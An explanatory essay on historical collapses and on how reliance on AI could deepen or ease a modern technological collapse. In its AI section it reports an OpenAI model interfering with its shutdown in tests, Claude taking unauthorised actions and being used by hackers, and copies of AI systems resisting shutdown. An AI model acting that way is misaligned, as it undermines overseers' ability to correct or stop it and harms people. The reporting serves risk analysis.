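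Writing vanished so completely because few people had ever used it. Scholars have identified the handwriting of only a few dozen clerks at Pylos. They mostly recorded taxes, rations and offerings for the palace, so without it they had nothing to record. People also stopped building palaces and large stone tombs and painting frescoes. Potters kept using the wheel, however, and smiths learned to work iron, which had been rare.

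Kemp writes in *The rewards of ruin* that archaeologists estimate Greece lost 40 to 60 per cent of its population, but he thinks such figures are probably exaggerated. Researchers often infer population from the number of objects and settlements they find, and a family that moves from a town to a wooden hut in the hills leaves much less behind. Some Greeks also moved to the islands and Cyprus.

Ordinary Greeks may have gained something when the Mycenaean palaces fell. Kemp reports that Mycenaean kings were on average about six centimetres taller than peasants, which suggests that the kings ate better. Kemp also reports that men across the eastern Mediterranean grew taller after the palaces fell. The Pylos tablets list hundreds of women who worked for the palace in return for food, but nobody knows whether they became free farmers or starved when the rations stopped.

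### The Classic Maya cities

Maya kings ruled dozens of competing cities in the forests of what are now Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico. Between about 760 and 910, one city after another stopped putting up dated monuments. Farmers left as well as kings. Archaeologists using airborne laser surveys estimated in 2018 that 7 to 11 million people lived in the central lowlands at the peak, and some districts later lost around 90 per cent of their population.

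That is the same percentage as in the forecast for an American blackout, but the decline took much longer. A district that lost 90 per cent of its people over 150 years would have shrunk by about 1.5 per cent a year. Emigration and a lower birth rate could cause that without any year of mass death. Many people probably moved north, where Chichén Itzá became a great city, or to lakes and coasts. Lake sediments and stalagmites show severe droughts during the decline, so some people probably died of hunger. Inscriptions also describe frequent wars.

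The Maya lost fewer skills than the Britons did. They stopped carving royal histories and using the Long Count, the calendar on their monuments, and in the south they stopped building tall stone temples. But scribes kept writing books on bark paper until the sixteenth century, when Spanish priests burned most of the books.

It is hard to say who was better off after the Maya collapse. Farmers no longer had to build temples or supply a royal court. But Tikal, one of the largest cities, had no river, and its people depended on reservoirs in the dry season. Once nobody maintained the reservoirs, few people could live there. The anthropologist Lori Wright studied skeletons from the Pasión river region and found no general decline in diet as the collapse approached. Far fewer skeletons have been found from afterwards, so they can't show whether the people who left ate better.

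### Jared Diamond and his critics

In *Collapse*, Diamond argued that societies fail through some mixture of environmental damage, climate change, hostile neighbours, lost trading partners and poor decisions. He thought the Maya had worn out their soil by clearing too many hillsides for a growing population, and that drought then made matters worse while their kings concentrated on wars and monuments.

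*Questioning Collapse* stresses that people often outlive their states, and it criticizes Jared Diamond for blaming societies for choosing to fail. It argues that a Maya family that left a dry and warlike district made a sensible choice. Critics also disputed some of Diamond's facts. On Rapa Nui (Easter Island), the archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo blamed much of the deforestation on rats that ate palm seeds, and much of the population loss on slave raids and European diseases.

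Diamond and his critics mostly agree that the southern Maya cities emptied. Diamond counts the people and institutions a place lost, while his critics trace where the people went. The critics' approach is better for judging whether ordinary people survived, but it makes the answer depend on migration. A family could leave Tikal because other places still had water and farmland.

Kemp objects instead that four of Diamond's five main historical cases were small, isolated communities, and three were on islands. He considers the Bronze Age Mediterranean more like the modern world, because its states depended on one another through trade and diplomacy.

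### Norse Greenland

The Norse settlement in Greenland, one of Diamond's small communities, disappeared completely. Farmers settled the south-west in about 985, and the population probably peaked at 1,400 to 2,200 around 1300 (Jackson, Arneborg and colleagues, 2018, *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland*). The settlers traded walrus ivory and hides for iron and other necessities, and depended on ships from Europe because they had no suitable timber for ocean-going ships.

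From the middle of the thirteenth century, Greenland's climate cooled, winters lengthened and sea ice spread. Hay harvests shrank and more livestock died. European merchants found other sources of walrus products, and few ships came after the early fifteenth century. The last known written record of the Norse settlers is of a wedding in 1408, and archaeologists think the last farms were empty by about 1450.

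Diamond argued that the Norse had damaged their soil and refused to learn from the Inuit, who lived well in the same region. Jackson and colleagues found that soil erosion was less widespread than writers often claim and had little effect on the hay crop. They also found that the Norse had adapted a great deal. Small farms gave up pigs and kept more goats, and the share of food from the sea rose from about 40 to about 80 per cent. But the settlers never adopted Inuit harpoons or sealskin clothing, and they went on farming and building churches. Jackson and colleagues partly agree with Diamond about this failure to adopt Inuit ways, but they attribute it to what Norse children learned on farms and to distant relations with the Inuit, which made it hard to learn from them.

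The Norse settlement could have emptied without a massacre or a famine. If 2,000 people lived there in 1300, a net loss of about 13 a year would have left no one by 1450, and many historians think young people gradually left for Iceland or Norway. The Norse do not seem to have joined the Inuit, since a large genetic study of modern Greenlanders found no sign of Norse ancestry from that time. The most relevant lesson for survivors of a technological collapse is that the settlers could feed themselves but could not replace their ships and iron.

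### How far did living standards fall after Rome?

Historians disagree about the western empire as a whole much as they do about the Maya. From the 1970s many, most famously Peter Brown, described the end of Roman rule as a gradual transformation. Latin continued to develop into French and Spanish, the Church grew stronger, and many aristocrats kept their estates. An aristocrat in southern France may have noticed little change except that he paid taxes to a different ruler.

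The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins replied that this view did not fit what archaeologists had found. In *The Fall of Rome*, an extract from his book published by Oxford University Press, he describes how a peasant in northern Italy under Roman rule could eat from tableware made near Naples, store liquids in a North African jar and sleep under a tiled roof. In the fifth to seventh centuries, living standards in the west fell for everyone "from peasants to kings". Potters in the former empire did not match the quality, quantity and wide distribution of Roman pottery until perhaps the fourteenth century, about 800 years later.

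The military historian Bret Devereaux reviews the evidence in *Collections* (2022), on his blog ACOUP, and largely sides with Ward-Perkins. He thinks the historians who stress continuity are right about language and religion, but that ordinary people's lives got worse. Animal bones, a rough measure of how much meat people ate, became much rarer in Italy after about 450. The average height of cows rose from 115.5 centimetres before the Romans to 120 under them, then fell to 112 in the early Middle Ages, probably because farmers were too poor to feed their animals well.

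Brown argues in his defence that the Roman economy had never been very sophisticated, so there was less to lose. Devereaux counters that shipwrecks suggest Roman merchants moved bulk goods by sea on a scale that later centuries did not match. Pottery from a single town in southern France has turned up in Scotland, Libya and Portugal.

A population can fall even when farmers lose none of their skills. Under Rome, a district with good olive land could sell oil and buy grain, and it had money for draught animals, which also supplied manure. When trade became unreliable, each family had to grow a bit of everything on whatever land it had, and it owned fewer animals, so the same fields fed fewer people. According to Devereaux, violence accounts for only part of the decline, and most of the extra deaths were probably among poorly fed mothers and babies. By one estimate, Italy did not regain its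 second-century population until about 1250.

Field surveys support a large fall in population. The number of known sites fell by three-quarters in one area near Rome and by half or more across much of the west. These counts probably exaggerate the loss, because later people built in wood and used less pottery, which makes their villages easy to miss.

### Kemp's argument that many people gained

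Kemp accepts that collapse can bring hunger and violence, but he argues that many people lived better once an empire had gone. Most early states took grain and labour from their subjects and gave them little in return. A review of 28 premodern states found that inequality averaged more than three-quarters of the possible maximum, where one person owns everything beyond what the others need to survive. After a collapse, people paid less tax and ate a more varied diet, and they caught fewer diseases because they left crowded cities. Workers were scarcer, so they could bargain for better pay.

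Most people have probably heard about earlier collapses from those who lost the most. Egypt's Old Kingdom ended around 2181 BC, and a later poem about its end spends more lines complaining that the poor had become rich than it does on war. The poem's writer worked for a pharaoh, who had good reason to make life without a pharaoh look terrible. Archaeologists have found that ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common after the Old Kingdom ended.

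Kemp also argues that collapses displace far more people than they kill. Syria's civil war may have killed about 656,500 people, while about 14 million fled their homes. Rome's population fell from about a million to 30,000, but many residents probably left when the free grain stopped.

His modern example is Somalia, where the dictatorship of Mohamed Siad Barre fell in 1991. A decade later, deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30 per cent, infant mortality by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by almost 20 per cent. Most measures improved more than in neighbouring countries, although school enrolment and adult literacy fell. But this before-and-after comparison leaves out a famine in 1991 and 1992 that killed perhaps 200,000 Somalis or more. Somalis also had foreign aid, imported medicine and money from relatives abroad, none of which would be available after a worldwide collapse.

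### The evidence from skeletons

Much of Kemp's argument about ancient societies depends on bones. Children who eat poorly or are often ill usually grow into shorter adults, and some illnesses leave marks on bones and teeth. Kemp reports that people in continental Europe grew taller and had fewer decayed teeth and bone lesions after the Western Roman Empire fell. Baten, Steckel and colleagues (2019) also found that early medieval Europeans were surprisingly healthy, partly because the sixth-century plague left more land and food for each survivor.

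In England the pattern looks different. *Heights across the last 2000 years in England* (Galofré-Vilà, Hinde and Guntupalli) found from thigh bone measurements that people grew taller in the Roman period and then steadily shorter in the early Middle Ages. The archaeologist Rebecca Pitt's study of more than 600 skeletons supports Kemp's view of Roman rule but provides less evidence about what came after. According to The Spectator, about a quarter of infants from before the Roman conquest showed signs of ill health, compared with more than a third in her whole sample.

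Using the largest dataset for the empire, Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019), in *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire*, found that health worsened as the population grew and improved as it fell, although Romans ate better than the people before and after them. They attributed the worse health to diseases that spread through crowded cities and along trade routes. If they are right, people were shorter under Rome partly because it was richer and better connected, and their skeletons would be poor evidence that taxes had kept them hungry.

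Burial customs may also distort the results. Wealthy Romans often cremated their dead, which would leave too many poor people among the surviving skeletons and make Romans look less healthy than they were. Jongman and colleagues thought this effect was too small to matter, but Devereaux disagreed.

Height is also hard to interpret. After the Black Death, men became taller and women became shorter, and Kemp takes both changes as signs of better living conditions. In women's case, he reasons that well-fed girls reach puberty earlier and stop growing sooner. This is biologically plausible, but height is a weak test of living conditions if both increases and decreases can count as improvement. Average height also leaves out the people whose deaths left more for the survivors.

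### Would a modern collapse be worse?

Kemp thinks a collapse today would be much worse than earlier ones. One reason is what he calls the Somalia-Denmark rule, that a collapse does more harm when people rely on a helpful state. Somalis lost a government that had mistreated them, while Danes would lose hospitals, pensions and clean water.

Tainter noted that few people in an industrial country can grow their own food. According to Kemp, about 90 per cent of the Roman Empire's population lived in the countryside, whereas today only about a quarter of the world's workers farm. Past collapses usually hit cities hardest, and more than half of humanity has lived in towns and cities since 2007 or 2008.

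Farmers in earlier collapses could also get most of their tools locally. A fifth-century Briton could plough with an ox and a mostly wooden plough, and a village smith could turn a Roman hinge into a knife. The average European now uses about 230,000 kilocalories of energy a day, nearly 60 times as much as an ice-age hunter-gatherer, and very little of it comes from nearby. But writing could not disappear with a few dozen clerks today, because most adults can read.

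Moving would also be harder now. Maya farmers could walk to better land, and Greenlanders could sail to Iceland when a ship came. States now claim almost all habitable land, and neighbours might close their borders, as China did to many North Koreans in the 1990s. If only one country collapsed, many of its people might still escape, as millions of Syrians did. In a worldwide collapse, refugees would find the same shortages wherever they went, except in regions that depended little on industry.

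Weapons are the clearest difference from the past. Kemp attributes most of the violence in collapses to a small group, mainly former soldiers and mercenaries fighting for control. The Roman army's successors fought with swords and spears, while modern governments stockpile about 10,000 nuclear warheads. If a war between collapsing states used many of them, a nuclear winter could ruin harvests even in countries that took no part.

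## Does dependence on AI change the answer?

Earlier societies collapsed through war, drought and lost trade. Modern societies also depend on software, a growing share of which is artificial intelligence (AI). AI could help cause a technological collapse, and it could make recovery harder or easier.

How much reliance on AI matters depends on what goes wrong. A chatbot outage lasting an afternoon is an inconvenience, but an AI system that kept attacking power grids could be worse than any disaster on record. The table compares five scenarios, and its entries are judgements.

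| Scenario | How long | How wide | Outside help | Does the cause persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared AI or cloud service fails | Hours to days | Often worldwide, but only among its users | Plenty | No |
| People use AI to attack infrastructure | Hours to weeks, or longer if large equipment breaks | One region, or many at once | Usually | Only if the attackers return |
| AI systems act against people | Unknown | Possibly worldwide | Possibly none | Yes |
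| People switch off AI or networks on purpose | As long as the reason lasts | One country or the whole world | Depends on how many countries take part | The reason may persist |
| People slowly lose skills to AI | Decades | Wherever people rely on AI | Depends on what else fails | Until people retrain |

### When a shared service fails

Many organisations that seem independent buy the same software or rent computers from the same company. A common-mode failure is one fault that disables many systems at once because they share a component or supplier.

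On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 per cent of the total, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024). Many of the crashed computers belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, so the damage was far larger than you would expect from that share. Hospitals cancelled operations and some American emergency call centres were out of service for several hours, according to Communications of the ACM. Airline staff checked in passengers by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 4,600 flights in three days, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

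CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed computers could not download the fix. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that technicians had to repair them one at a time. Some companies had stored the codes for unlocking their computers on servers that had also crashed. About 97 per cent of the machines were working again six days later. Fortune's *CrowdStrike blames ‘undetected error’ for outage that grounded thousands of flights* (2024) reported that the company promised to release later updates in stages so that a bad one would reach fewer customers.

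Cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, create a similar risk. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted thousands of websites and apps for about 14 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. The outage affected Medicare, payment apps and WhatsApp, according to Axios (2025). Two automated programs had interfered with each other and left a blank entry in the directory that tells computers where to find a database. The automation could not correct the entry, so engineers fixed it by hand.

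Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, had an outage the following month. A file used by its machine-learning system for spotting automated visitors grew too large and crashed the software that carries customers' traffic. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

AI services can fail at the same time too. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems, which Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) called unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about half an hour, and later had a second fault. Anthropic, which makes Claude, blamed an infrastructure problem. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, and Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, apologised to "compute partners" affected by an outage at its Memphis computing centre.

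Nobody has confirmed a common cause of the outages, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the companies share a hidden dependency. A shared supplier could explain part of the overlap, and users who lost one chatbot may also have overloaded another.

Smaller failures are routine. Claude's error rates were higher than usual for 78 minutes on 23 November (IsAIDownNow, *Claude problems on 23 November 2026*, 2026). Two days later, ChatGPT's error rates were higher than usual for more than four hours (IsAIDownNow, *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026*, 2026).

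CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) cites an estimate that unplanned downtime costs the world's 2,000 largest companies an average of $300 million each per year. But power and water supplies kept running during these outages, and engineers had working computers and telephones to make repairs with. Such a failure would come close to a technological collapse only if the failed service also ran power, water and food supplies, and nobody could run them without it.

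### How much infrastructure depends on AI

Grid operators use AI mostly for advice, such as forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output, and warnings of likely equipment failures. In 2025 California's grid operator began testing a generative AI tool that sorts reports of planned outages. Older kinds of automation still do most of the second-by-second control, with people supervising from control rooms. Water companies use AI to find leaks and schedule pumps. Logistics companies probably depend on it more, because software often determines what warehouses order and which lorry carries it. There are no good public figures on how many of these organisations could manage without AI.

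Losing advice can still be dangerous. In August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working without the operators noticing. They did not realise that power lines were failing, and a major North American blackout followed.

Several companies have suddenly had to go back to manual work. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya disabled the computers of Maersk, one of the world's largest shipping companies. Staff took bookings by hand and on their own phones, and Maersk's chairman later said that they had handled about 80 per cent of the usual volume. Engineers were able to reinstall 45,000 computers in ten days partly because one copy of a vital directory had survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the attack.

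When hackers hit the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, some plants switched to manual work, and retired employees came back to show colleagues how. In November 2023 hackers got into the controls of a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The water authority ran the station by hand, and customers did not lose water.

Each of these organisations still had power, roads, and staff who remembered older methods or could read a manual. They also only had to manage for days or weeks.

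### Attacks on infrastructure

The best-known example of manual recovery in a power grid comes from Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, hackers attacked three regional electricity companies, opening switches at about 30 substations and cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment control rooms used to operate substations remotely, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the blackout.

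Engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand. Power returned within one to six hours. The control systems took far longer to repair, and more than two months later the companies were still doing some of the work manually. A second attack, in December 2016, cut about a fifth of Kyiv's power for roughly an hour, and engineers again restored it by hand.

Ukraine recovered quickly because the switches still worked by hand, the staff knew how to use them and the attackers had not broken any large equipment. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2016 that many American grid control systems have no manual backup, so recovering from a similar attack there could take longer.

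Attacks that break machines would do more lasting harm. Denkenberger and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and a 2013 attack in which gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a Californian substation. Repairs to the substation took about a month. If an attack destroyed many of the largest transformers, replacements could take a year or more to arrive.

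AI reduces the skilled labour a cyberattack needs. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though it sometimes invented results, and the hackers broke into only a few of their targets. They were spying and did not shut anything down. AI models have since become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

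The main danger to a grid is probably a blackout over an area too large for neighbours to help. The Ukrainian attackers spent months studying three companies. If AI did that work for hundreds of companies at once, a few people might cause such a blackout. They would still need to understand many different kinds of equipment, and getting into an office network is much easier than controlling a substation.

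Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers to find flaws first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on the abilities of both sides. Rushed repairs also have risks, as CrowdStrike's update showed. Fortune reported in November 2026 that flawed patches were disrupting banks and airlines.

A severe cyberattack on the American grid need not cause a famine if engineers restore power within weeks or a few months, according to the food-supply model by Blouin and colleagues, which assumes that the attack ends.

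### AI systems that act against people

An AI system could also cause harm without anyone asking it to, for example if its training gave it a goal its makers did not intend. Evidence of such behaviour comes mostly from tests. In 2025 Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down, but it interfered with the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs. In September 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic had paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorised actions. No known blackout has been caused by an AI system acting against its operators.

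Sienicki and Sienicki examined how an AI failure could lead to a permanent disaster. They count extinction, a collapse without recovery, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future as permanent disasters. They mainly argue that evidence for one step towards such a disaster is not evidence for every step.

For a local failure to become global, it first has to spread through systems that depend on one another. Later failures then have to slow the repair of earlier ones, as when a telephone outage delays the crews sent to fix it. Governments, companies and emergency services also have to lose the ability to organise a response. Spare equipment, other suppliers and emergency procedures can stop the process at any point, but they can fail together if they all rely on the same network.

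Even a global catastrophe would not be permanent unless something also prevented recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as

P(permanent disaster) = p(1 − Q) + r

where p is the chance of a catastrophe involving AI, Q is the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss after one, and r is the chance of permanent loss without any sudden catastrophe, for example because people gradually hand over control. They give no values. If p were 10 per cent and r were zero, a Q of 95 per cent would make the total risk 0.5 per cent, and a Q of 50 per cent would make it 5 per cent.

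The formula follows from the rules of probability, so the disagreement is about the numbers put into it. Researchers who expect humanity to survive a collapse are in effect giving Q a high value, partly because they think scattered groups would fail independently of one another. An AI system that could find and harm every group would remove that protection, but only if it kept working after the power failed. It would need electricity, computers and spare parts too.

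Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis is conceptual and tests no real system. It is a good argument against concluding that AI could end humanity just because it could disrupt a grid, but it does not show that the risk is small.

### Why a cause that resists repair matters

Continuing damage can delay repairs far more than its size suggests. Suppose a disaster disables 1,000 substations and crews repair 20 a day. If nothing else breaks, they finish in 50 days. If an attacker disables another 15 a day, the number out of service falls by only five a day and repairs take 200 days, which is about as long as the world's food stores would last by the most hopeful estimates. If the attacker disables 20 a day, the crews never finish.

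An active opponent could also learn from the repairs. Closing a switch by hand works well once, but attackers who expect it may target the equipment itself next time. They might also imitate officials in messages to the public, so people would not know which instructions to believe. Nobody could say when power would return, which would make it harder to ration food and, judging by St Croix in 1989, to keep order.

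The closest real example is Ukraine after October 2022, when Russia began regularly attacking the power system with missiles and drones. Between March and June 2024 these attacks destroyed or damaged about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of what the country needs at its winter peak. Crews often repaired the same sites several times. People had scheduled power cuts, sometimes for most of the day, but the country did not collapse.

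Ukraine's experience suggests that people can adapt even when the cause of a failure continues for years. But Ukraine received transformers, generators, electricity and air defences from abroad. Without these, repairs might well have fallen behind the damage. Most disaster research comes from places where the danger had passed and help was arriving, so it is a weak guide to a worldwide failure whose cause is still active.

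### Switching AI or networks off on purpose

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that turning off a dangerous AI system often works when it is one model running on known machines. Shutdown is harder if copies are running in several places, if nobody notices the problem in time, or if hospitals, banks and utilities depend on the system. It also cannot undo what the system has already done.

Governments would then have to decide how much to switch off. Closing only the data centres that run AI would be like a long failure of a shared service. Something similar happened on a small scale in Italy in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks after a ruling by the data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, partly because people found ways around the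 block. Workers depend on AI much more now, so a similar ban would probably do more harm.

Cutting the internet would stop many payments, deliveries and phone calls. Governments fairly often cut access within their own borders, and the campaign group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. In Indian-administered Kashmir, the government cut access in August 2019 and did not restore fast mobile internet until February 2021. Businesses there lost a lot of money, but people still had electricity and goods from outside.

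Denkenberger and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which people cut off the world's electricity to stop an AI system that is out of control. The equipment would be undamaged, so engineers could begin restarting the grids as soon as the danger passed, though this would still be slow. If the danger did not pass, turning the power back on might also restart the AI system, and people would have to choose between that risk and hunger.

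### Do people lose skills to AI?

Manual recovery needs people who can still do the work, but letting a machine do a task can cause people to lose the ability to do it themselves, which is called deskilling. The most discussed evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to highlight growths on the screen. The centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. Adjusted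 for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31 per cent lower.

The fall is surprising because the 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 795 of the study's colonoscopies before AI arrived and 1,382 after, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* that such factors might explain the result.

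*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other published criticisms of the study. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not fall. A serious loss of skill would probably have lowered that number, though advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could easily have missed a small change.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They found no lasting gain or loss. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.)

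| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443 | 5,013 |
| What doctors had to find | An adenoma | A growth of at least 5 mm |
| When researchers tested unaided skill | While doctors used AI on other days | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| Success rate before AI, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Unaided success rate afterwards, experienced doctors | 22.4% | 27.2% |

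Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill in Poland may have been temporary. If so, doctors might regain it soon after losing the AI. But some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last stage, and the researchers could have missed a small effect.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI in diagnosis and treated the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation. There is also some evidence of the opposite effect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

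In experiments with ordinary tasks, people who had used AI did worse on their own than people who had not, even within a single session. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading questions. Those who had used AI solved 76 per cent of the last three questions after losing access to it, compared with 89 per cent for those who never had it. They also skipped more questions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for the others. This result is less convincing because weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that the loss of skill depends on how people use AI, particularly on whether they let it give them the answers.

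These experiments measure lost practice over minutes, so aviation is a better guide to what automation does over years. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and deciding what to do next without the computer.

Grid operators could have the same problem. An engineer may remember how to close a switch but no longer know which of 500 switches to close first. This loss of skill would not start a technological collapse, but it could prolong one. It would matter less to the far larger number of people who would need to farm by hand, because most people lacked that skill long before AI.

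### Could AI help people recover?

AI could also shorten a collapse. It can compare drone photographs to find broken power lines, help engineers work out the order in which to restart power stations, and translate the manual for an unfamiliar transformer. If some power stations still worked, governments could send electricity to a few data centres as well as to hospitals and water pumps. Nobody has yet tested any of this in a long national blackout.

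AI could also teach survivors. In 2024, a World Bank project in Benin City, Nigeria, gave secondary-school students a chatbot and a teacher's guidance in after-school sessions for six weeks. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than students who had not been selected, a large gain for such a short course. Survivors might similarly learn to save seed or treat an infected wound, although mistakes would do them far more harm.

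A small AI model can run on a laptop without an internet connection. A laptop that draws 50 watts for four hours uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours, which a 100-watt solar panel can supply on a sunny day. One machine could answer questions for a whole village until a part failed, probably within several years. But small models make more mistakes than large ones, and villages using the same model would get the same wrong advice. The model might describe a general method correctly but lack information about the local soil, and it could not supply seed or tools. People would get more from it if they also had books and an experienced farmer.

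### Spending and backups

In 2021, Denkenberger and colleagues asked whether the next dollar would do more for the long-term future if spent on preparing for a loss of industry or on AI safety. They made two versions of their calculation and ran each many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. One version relied partly on a poll at a conference of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money, and one of the researchers chose the values for the other.

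| | Confidence that preparing for lost industry is better: next dollar | Confidence after $30 million of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Values partly from the poll | Over 99% | 88% |
| One researcher's values | 99% | 50% |

The confidence falls as spending rises because the cheapest and most useful preparations come first. In 2021 hardly anybody was paying for them, which largely explains the high numbers. The result does not mean that losing industry was the greater danger. The researchers also warned that errors in their models would probably reduce the confidence, and several of them worked for ALLFED, which promotes such preparations. They treated the two risks as mostly separate, although AI could cause a loss of industry. AI has advanced so much since then that the comparison should be redone with new numbers.

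They estimate that protecting the world's grids against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost about $100 billion, and protection against cyberattacks would cost more. Their cheaper proposals include the shortwave radio network and early warnings that tell people to store water before a large power cut.

Other proposals would keep manual control available. The 2015 attack on Ukraine led American senators to propose a programme to study simple backups for the grid, such as manual controls, and Congress approved it in 2019. In May 2025 American security and energy agencies advised infrastructure operators to practise running their systems manually. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent engineers to Plum Island, New York, in 2018 to restart a dead section of grid while a team of hackers kept attacking it.

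Companies can reduce failures that hit many systems at once by releasing updates in stages and using more than one cloud provider, as University of Colorado Boulder (2025) recommends. A second provider costs more and helps only if it does not depend on the first. Households are buying backup generators. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Costco was selling out of them, after Britain and the Pentagon told people in October to get ready.

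Manual backups need people as well as equipment. A utility has to pay staff to practise work they may never do, and it has to train new ones before the old ones retire. The Ukrainian crews had about 30 substations to visit in 2015, whereas the United States has tens of thousands, most with no staff on site.
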